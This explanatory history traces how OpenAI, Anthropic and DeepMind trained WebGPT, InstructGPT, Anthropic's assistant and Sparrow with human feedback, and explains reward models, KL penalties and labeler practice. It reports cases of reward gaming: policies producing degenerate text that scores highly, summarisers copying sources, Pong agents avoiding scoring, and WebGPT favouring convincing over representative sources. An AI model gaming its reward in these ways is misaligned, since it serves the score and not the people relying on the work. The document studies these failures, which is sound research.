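# How OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind came to train assistants with human feedback, 2021–2022

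## Training with human feedback, and what was known by the end of 2020

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Between December 2021 and September 2022, three AI labs published four assistants built on language models and trained in roughly this way.

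| Date | System | Lab | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | OpenAI | Answers questions in a paragraph or so, with references that it collects through a text-only web browser |
| January 2022 (announcement), March 2022 (paper) | InstructGPT | OpenAI | Follows written instructions of many kinds |
| April 2022 | An assistant without a name | Anthropic | Helps with text tasks in conversation and declines harmful requests |
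| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Answers questions in dialogue, with evidence from web searches, under a list of 23 rules |

OpenAI then trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, by nearly the same method as InstructGPT, and other companies adopted RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026, treats RLHF as one component of "post-training", the long sequence of stages that follows a model's initial training on web text. Other components include imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer, faster-moving method that uses a program to check whether mathematics or code is correct instead of relying on human preferences.

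### Why a text predictor makes a poor assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers run it over a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to give a high probability to whatever token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. Lambert compares how two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based social services, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, called post-training, gives Bush and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

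A base model rambles because it was trained to predict web pages, and web pages ramble. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes this as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not by itself remove this mismatch.

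The obvious remedy is to collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. This helps a good deal, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave several reasons why it falls short. The imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong one of two synonyms. It trains the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. When the model writes at length, it drifts into text unlike anything it trained on, where it performs worse. Imitation is also unlikely to make a model much better than the people it imitates.

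It would be better to optimise the quality of answers directly, but no program can compute quality for most of what an assistant does. The Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), starts from this problem. People can often recognise a good answer, however, even one they could not have written. RLHF is a way to get a lot of training from a limited number of these human judgements.

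### How the training works

Training with human feedback usually begins with imitation. In *supervised fine-tuning*, people write example answers and the model trains on them, which teaches it the question-and-answer format and gives the later stages a sensible starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. It is optional, though. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) replaced it with something close to a fixed prompt.

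Next, people compare the model's outputs. These labelers, as the papers call them, are mostly contractors. They read a prompt with two or more outputs and pick the best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for marks out of ten, which carry more information, but gave it up. Two good labelers would use the scale differently. Marks could bunch at 7 and 8, so a careless worker with a simple strategy could pass the quality checks. Marks also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing model's outputs.

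A comparison records only which output won, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The *reward model* supplies it. This is normally a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

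If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 mean the same as scores of 1 and 0, and the zero can go anywhere; Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average human-written summary. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where a gap in points likewise translates into a chance of winning. (A reward difference of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points.)

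Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. For each pair in which a labeler preferred A, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

If a person prefers A and the model already had A ahead by 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were level, the loss is 0.69, and if A was behind by 1, it is 1.31. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last, so the model learns most from the choices it failed to predict. People also make mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption turns the 73% into 71% and caps predictions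 at 95%, which keeps a single mistaken answer from counting for too much.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the *policy*, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI and Anthropic used PPO, and DeepMind used A2C for Sparrow. Both algorithms work, but the harder problem is that the reward model is an estimate from limited data, and a policy optimized hard enough against it ends up producing text that scores well without being good. A model that Ziegler and colleagues trained without restraint to write cheerful prose continued a sentence about love with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

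The restraint is a deduction from the reward, the *KL penalty*:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to that answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the size of the deduction for moving away from that model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If β is 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, and the policy has made each token of a 40-token summary twice as likely as before, the logarithm is 40 × 0.693, or 27.7, and the deduction is 1.39. To match the reward of a summary whose probability has not changed, this one needs a score 1.39 higher, which by the formula above means that people should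 prefer it about 80% of the time.

One can also write down the policy that maximises the penalised reward. As Ziegler and colleagues note, it is the starting model reweighted by the scores:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, while a small β lets the reward model's scores outweigh the penalty. Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the reward model, which is reliable only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one early reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, then less as the penalty weakened further, even though the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

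A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n*, the model draws n answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. This needs no extra training, but every reply takes n times the computation. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on their largest *WebGPT* model. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, while they preferred the reinforcement-learning version only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought no significant gain. Part of best-of-n's advantage may be specific to models that browse, since 64 attempts visit many more pages and the choice among them is made with hindsight. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, the two methods gave similar quality at the same average score, but best-of-n drifted less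 from the starting model. Its divergence from that model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for 64 draws and only 6.6 for 2,048.

The WebGPT model that OpenAI presented as its best therefore used no reinforcement learning. It belongs with the other three systems because it used human comparisons and a reward model, so "RLHF" is a slightly loose name for what the labs had in common.

### Three papers, 2017 to 2020

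Apart from small exceptions, everything in that description was in print by September 2020, in three papers that OpenAI led or co-led. But nobody had yet published work that applied the full method to a general assistant.

The 2017 paper, by OpenAI and DeepMind, did not involve language. Others had already trained agents on human ratings and rankings, but on small problems, often with hand-built features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to apply the idea to the large neural-network agents of the day. Their agent never saw the score of the task it was doing. A person watched pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, which took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while continuing to train the agent against the latest version of that model.

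On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human choices per task brought the agents nearly level with agents that had access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were weaker, though with 5,500 choices the agents improved on most of them. In the racing game Enduro they beat a standard agent with access to the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert the agent never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The most persuasive demonstration may be a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 judgements, which the researchers gave in under an hour. It is far from clear how one would write a reward function for that behaviour.

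When the team behind that paper gathered all the comparisons before training began, the agents exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. According to a footnote in the paper, an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 human judgements cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback had become about as cheap as the computing it went with, at least for judgements that anyone could make in a few seconds.

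Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, all at OpenAI, applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in music and dialogue. Labelers working through the company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs. In the two easier tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons did not improve the results.

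After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the model wrote summaries that labelers preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. However, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and Ziegler and colleagues called the resulting models "smart copiers". Copying does keep a summary truthful, and by the researchers' own check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. But labelers had not been told to penalize copying, and some probably looked for it as a quick test of accuracy. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model on both datasets.

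The reward model had learned what the labelers preferred, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues mostly blamed data quality. When picking the best of four samples, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers less than half the time, and collecting judgements continuously during training made poor labeling hard to catch. The paper also reports a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so that training favoured the text people disliked most, while keeping it in fluent English. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else while the researchers were asleep. OpenAI released the code for a smaller model, along with some of the labels.

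Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the quality of the data. They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches between rounds of training. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often their choices matched the researchers' own. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because picking from two is easier than picking from four. The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters in the style of GPT-3, and they started from supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries.

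This time the result held up. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained by imitation alone. The larger feedback model did better still. It won about 65% of the time even after a correction for length, which matters because the models wrote longer summaries and labelers liked them. Without any training on news, it also summarized news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. The researchers acknowledge that they could not afford to pay labelers to write demonstrations for as many hours as they had spent comparing summaries, so the experiment does not settle which is the better use of a labeler's time.

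The work was also expensive, taking about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model and thousands of hours of labelers' time. Stiennon and colleagues released the full set of comparisons, code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and an appendix with learning rates, batch sizes and the value of β. They also suggested other tasks for the method, including dialogue and question answering. Anyone who read the paper closely in the autumn of 2020 could learn the method, but to use it they would still have needed a large language model, a team of labelers, a great deal of computing, and practical knowledge of how to keep such a training run from failing, which papers convey rather badly.

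### Three explanations

How, then, did three labs come to publish such similar systems within ten months?

One possibility is *independent development*, in which a lab reached the method without relying on another lab's papers or people. This is plausible because each lab had a large model that predicted web text, wanted it to behave as people would like, and had no program that could score its behaviour. Something similar had happened in 2019, when Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were doing related work. The two teams had no authors in common. If the labs also worked independently in 2021 and 2022, their systems should share the broad idea but differ in details that could be handled in several ways, such as whether people rate or compare outputs and what form the penalty takes. Their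 papers should cite one another as related work, without building on one another's methods.

Under *diffusion by publication*, a lab took the method from public papers, code or data. If so, its papers should cite the earlier work where they describe their methods, and use the same formulas and settings even where others would have worked as well. The timing of adoption should also follow the publication dates. The most useful prediction is that any lab with enough money and a good language model could do the same, whether or not it had ever hired anyone from OpenAI.

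*Diffusion by people* means that a lab gained the method through staff who moved there or through private contact. People who may have carried it include Dario Amodei, an author of all three early papers and of Anthropic's 2022 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, an author of the 2019 paper and the Sparrow paper. If the method spread this way, labs that received such people should have adopted it early, and other labs should have adopted it late or done something else. Shared habits that no paper describes should also appear, though outsiders seldom see those.

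These explanations can all be true of a single system. A lab might hire someone who knows how to run the training, take the loss function from a paper, and work out the rest of its data collection alone. The explanations are also hard to tell apart, because researchers who change employer go on citing their old papers. A researcher might cite Stiennon and colleagues after only reading their paper or after working alongside them. Labs that had the papers but lacked the people are more informative cases.

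OpenAI and DeepMind cannot have developed training with human feedback strictly independently, since researchers at the two labs wrote the 2017 paper together. It is still an open question whether DeepMind went from Atari games to a language assistant independently.

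## OpenAI's WebGPT and InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers wrote or co-wrote all three of the early papers on the method. Comparing WebGPT and InstructGPT shows which parts of it the lab kept from project to project and which it changed freely, and this gives a standard for judging how similar the other labs' systems are. OpenAI also published many working details about both assistants, which anyone could use.

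### A web browser made of text

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, further trained to search the web and answer open-ended questions in about a paragraph. Nakano and colleagues took nearly all the questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Many earlier question-answering systems had trained their own component for finding documents. The WebGPT researchers used Microsoft's Bing instead and trained the model to use it as a person would, by choosing a query, opening promising results, reading them and writing an answer.

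WebGPT's browser turns everything into text because the language model handles only text. At each step, the model gets a written summary that includes the question, its past actions and the part of the page now in view, and it replies with one command. Its commands include searching Bing, following a numbered link, finding a phrase on the page, scrolling, going back and returning to the top. Any text that isn't a valid command uses up a turn and does nothing. The next step starts from an updated summary, and the model has no access to anything the summary leaves out.

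The most important command is "Quote". When the model issues it, the browser searches the current page for the quoted words and, if it finds them, saves the passage with the page's title and domain name. The model therefore can't make up a quotation, though it can pick a misleading one. Browsing stops when the model ends it, when it has taken 100 actions, or when the saved passages reach a set length. The model then receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer from them.

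The researchers also had to stop the model from copying. Answers to ELI5 questions are already on the web, so the browser removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the forum's answer.

### Checking support instead of truth

In the 2017 experiments, a person needed three to five seconds to decide which of two video clips was better. Deciding which of two paragraphs about ocean tides is more accurate can take expert knowledge or several hours. WebGPT's quoted references exist mainly to make that decision manageable. Labelers judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and they were not expected to do their own research. According to OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT, this also makes the task less ambiguous, which reduces noise in the labels.

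Comparing two WebGPT answers took a labeler about ten minutes on average. The labeler read both answers, rated how trustworthy their sources were, marked each claim for support and relevance, and rated several separate qualities. The labeler then gave an overall verdict, in which unsupported information was supposed to count most. Training used only this verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

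For WebGPT, OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using a version of the model's browser with buttons, and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes, and the demonstrations and comparisons together took something like 5,100 hours. OpenAI hired the 56 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Surge AI. Most had a university degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. The researchers trained the reward model on around 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. At the end of the project, OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, so another lab could have trained a similar reward model without hiring labelers.

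References also bring a new problem, because training on these judgements pushes the model towards sources that labelers will find convincing, whether or not those sources represent the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They suggested training models to look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

### How WebGPT did, and why reinforcement learning dropped out

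The best version combined a 175-billion-parameter model, trained only to imitate the demonstrations, with best-of-64. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. That is a slim margin, but an informative one, because a model that only imitates people should win about half the time against them. (The researchers concede that imitation might do slightly better than that by being more consistent than people are.)

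WebGPT's answers beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, while the best earlier system had managed 23% with far less computing. The 69% is weaker evidence than the 56%. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and hired new contractors, who got only brief instructions and had no easy way to check facts. WebGPT's answers also read differently from Reddit's, so the contractors were not fully blind to the source, and many ELI5 questions get only a few careless replies.

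Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Much of GPT-3's truthfulness came from declining to answer. With a prompt that encouraged caution, it replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, sometimes from a bad source, and in one answer it said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

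As planned, OpenAI also trained WebGPT with reinforcement learning, using PPO with a KL penalty. To save computation, the researchers had the model write 15 extra answers from each set of references it gathered. The resulting model beat the imitation-trained model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 brought no significant improvement over best-of-64 alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of the final system for simplicity.

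Some of the gap comes from the extra computing that best-of-64 uses for every answer. The reward model probably also contributed, because it had learned mainly from answers written by imitation-trained and best-of-n models, and reinforcement learning produced answers less like those. The training records are consistent with this. The 175B policy had reached a KL divergence of about 12 from its starting model when the researchers stopped training it, whereas best-of-64 cannot exceed about 3.2. In the reward model's units, reinforcement learning's 58% win rate is a gain of 0.32 and best-of-64's 68% win rate is a gain of 0.75. Reinforcement learning therefore moved the model nearly four times as far for less than half the benefit. It also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

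The researchers carefully tuned the imitation-trained model, adjusting how long they trained it and how randomly it sampled. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Without this tuning, RLHF would have looked more successful.

### InstructGPT's three steps

InstructGPT had a much wider task, which was to do whatever OpenAI's customers asked. Customers used GPT-3 through an API, a paid service that lets software developers send text to a model and get text back. Ouyang and colleagues followed the same steps as the 2020 summarization work: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training a reward model, then PPO with a KL penalty.

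The InstructGPT researchers first had to find prompts. People had learned to prompt GPT-3 by starting a text for it to continue. One example in the paper is a list of baby names that breaks off after "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." Hardly anyone sent plain instructions, so the researchers asked contractors to write them. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some came with worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for API access. The researchers trained a first model on the contractors' answers to these prompts, and OpenAI released it to customers as a beta in January 2021. Customers then began typing instructions, which became the main source of data.

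| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers' prompts all came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified people that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information from the training data. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Only 8% were chat, so InstructGPT was not yet mainly a conversational system in 2022.

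The reward model had many more comparisons to learn from than prompts, because a ranking of four outputs gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each output appears in several pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also needed less computing. The reward model had 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the policy, because versions with 175 billion were unstable in training and would have needed much more computing during reinforcement learning.

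Training InstructGPT from GPT-3 took far less computing than the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, for the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. These figures leave out the labelers' work and the failed experiments, but computing would not have been the main obstacle for a lab that already had a large language model.

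### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. This comparison was indirect. Labelers compared each model's outputs with those of a 175B model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and they preferred the smaller InstructGPT's outputs to the baseline's more often than they did GPT-3's. In a direct comparison, they preferred the 175B InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

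GPT-3 does poorly when given only an instruction, so the researchers also compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 given a "few-shot" prompt, an opening passage that gets the model to follow instructions. Two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour writing prompts, and Almeida's was chosen based on reward model scores. InstructGPT still won 71% of the comparisons. The prompt evidently improved GPT-3, though much less than training did.

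InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks where the output should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a text. The result on TruthfulQA was less clear. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year they wrote only "more often". In both versions they thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who had helped create the test, for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the gains. By human ratings the improvement was small but significant.

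InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT also answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why one should eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and attributed one to "some experts".

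Ouyang and colleagues also tested the main alternative at the time, which needed no human comparisons. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from a large research collaboration, were models trained in 2021 on public datasets that had been rewritten as instructions, covering tasks like translation and sentiment classification. The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each project's data. Both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. In direct comparisons InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79%.

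The paper calls the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the one with supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers, but this understates the gap, since they won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against it. They probably lost because public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering with fixed answers. Those tasks made up about 18% of what API customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The test slightly favours InstructGPT, since the prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, but the FLAN and T0 comparison didn't include those prompts. The comparison is good evidence about what OpenAI's customers wanted, but weaker evidence about which method teaches a model more.

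By the end of 2021, a cheaper way to make a model follow instructions had been published. Any explanation of why the labs converged on RLHF has to account for their passing over a real alternative.

### The alignment tax

After reinforcement learning, the models did worse on several standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*, meaning ability that a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. They worried that if the better-behaved model were also less capable, developers would have a motive to use the more capable one instead.

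They traced the loss on public datasets and found a partial remedy. During reinforcement learning they also trained the model on passages from GPT-3's original training text, which keeps it in practice as a text predictor. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and it is the model that the name InstructGPT usually refers to. With the KL penalty written as before, it maximises

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

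In the new term, on the right, z is a passage from the original training text, π(z) is the probability the policy gives it, and γ sets how much the term counts. The researchers used eight such passages for every answer the policy wrote, and set γ to 27.8. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175B models, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining updates |
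|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

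With worked examples in the prompt, the fix recovered most of the lost performance, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labelers liked its outputs about as much as before. Without worked examples, the fix worked less consistently and recovered almost nothing on DROP. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone scored only 15.8 on DROP, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause of that loss.

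The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point. Raising β a hundredfold to 2.0 on the 1.3B model did not fully restore the lost ability, and the reward fell sharply. A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts seldom require. Training on general text protects those abilities directly.

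### Whose preferences these were

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the example answers, ranked the outputs and did most of the judging. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were best, how well the candidate answered delicate prompts, and which groups' sensitive topics the candidate felt able to recognise. OpenAI treated about 75% agreement as a soft requirement. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

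The labelers who preferred InstructGPT were people OpenAI had picked partly for agreeing with its researchers, and they followed instructions the researchers had written. They also had to guess what customers wanted, because they saw each prompt without knowing what it was for. The customers were an unusual group too, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards their networks. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, but the researchers paid only one person to judge most comparisons, so the data missed much of the disagreement.

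Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge all this and checked one part of it. They hired a second group from the same companies, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The result rules out the possibility that the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but it is little evidence of what people who would never do this kind of work would prefer.

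The labeling instructions also changed between training and evaluation. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those. InstructGPT's wins are therefore somewhat more impressive than they look, since its reward model was trained on a different standard from the one the judges applied. The training standard also helps explain why InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. Ouyang and colleagues had adopted Anthropic's aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" model, but left the problem of refusing requests to later work.

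Labeling instructions can also affect a model's manner. The instructions for InstructGPT asked for humility about uncertain facts, and the researchers suspect this is why the model hedged so much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

### Two projects in one lab

The evidence suggests that WebGPT and InstructGPT were separate but closely connected projects. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, which Lowe and Jan Leike led. Nakano and colleagues name no team, but they credit Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman with leading the work, writing the code and running all the experiments. None of these four is among InstructGPT's primary authors. Hilton later wrote, in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), that the company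 had teams for practical alignment of its deployed models and for "scalable alignment" of systems beyond human supervision, and that they worked closely together. He counted both WebGPT and InstructGPT as alignment research.

Hilton, Schulman, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Xu Jiang are authors of both papers. Ouyang, Wu and Jiang are the first three names on the InstructGPT paper, and the WebGPT leaders credit them with advice throughout the project. Wu and Jiang also made key contributions to WebGPT's code. Balaji, of the WebGPT team, assisted with a technical step on InstructGPT. Paul Christiano, who had helped to suggest the WebGPT project, was an author of the InstructGPT paper.

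WebGPT used some data from InstructGPT, as its team needed flawed answers for a small set of fact-checking questions and got them from an instruction-following model on OpenAI's API. The InstructGPT paper mentions WebGPT only as a method that future work could combine with its own to make models more truthful.

The WebGPT and InstructGPT papers share wording. Both describe making the reward model from the fine-tuned model "with the final unembedding layer removed", and both introduce reinforcement learning with "Once again following Stiennon et al." and continue in almost the same words. The InstructGPT team probably borrowed the wording from WebGPT, which came out three months earlier, though both teams may have drawn on an internal document. Both teams also set β to 0.02, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had mostly used 0.05. That may be chance, because the InstructGPT researchers tested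 several values and found 0.01 to 0.02 best.

OpenAI presented both systems as applications of existing methods. Its WebGPT announcement refers to the same general methods it had used before, and *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, calls RLHF "an existing technique". By that account, the new part of InstructGPT was its use in a product. On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, using an updated version trained slightly differently from the models in the paper.

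Yet the two teams made different choices, though they had the same colleagues and earlier papers to draw on. InstructGPT's labelers ranked whole sets of outputs, while WebGPT's compared pairs. WebGPT used a 175B reward model, a size that the InstructGPT researchers found unstable. The WebGPT team dropped reinforcement learning in favour of best-of-64, while InstructGPT relied on it, probably in part because writing 64 answers to every customer's request would have cost too much. Since two teams in one company could differ this much, similar differences between companies, such as DeepMind's choice of A2C over PPO, are weak evidence that they worked independently. Small matches that the task did not require, like a phrase or a coefficient, are stronger evidence of contact.

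## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic described its assistant in two papers. The first, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, came out in December 2021, the same month as WebGPT and three months before the InstructGPT paper. In it, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined what the assistant should be like, tested how closely a model could match that definition with only a prompt, and looked for a way to train a reward model with less human preference data. The second paper, in April 2022, added reinforcement learning.

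### Three criteria and a long prompt

Askell and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH for short. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It must also be honest about its own abilities, and imitating a humble expert is not enough. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

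The criteria overlap. Honesty arguably follows from helpfulness and harmlessness, since people value not being deceived, but the researchers listed it separately for practical reasons. They considered adding a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that accepts correction and carries out instructions as intended. They thought the hard conflicts would be between different people. If one person wants help building a bomb, for example, an assistant cannot serve both that person and everyone else, and the criteria do not determine whose interests come first. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers adopted Anthropic's three criteria within months.

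The first version of the assistant needed no training beyond that of the underlying language model. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and the team placed them as a prompt before whatever a user typed. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so it answers as that assistant would. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

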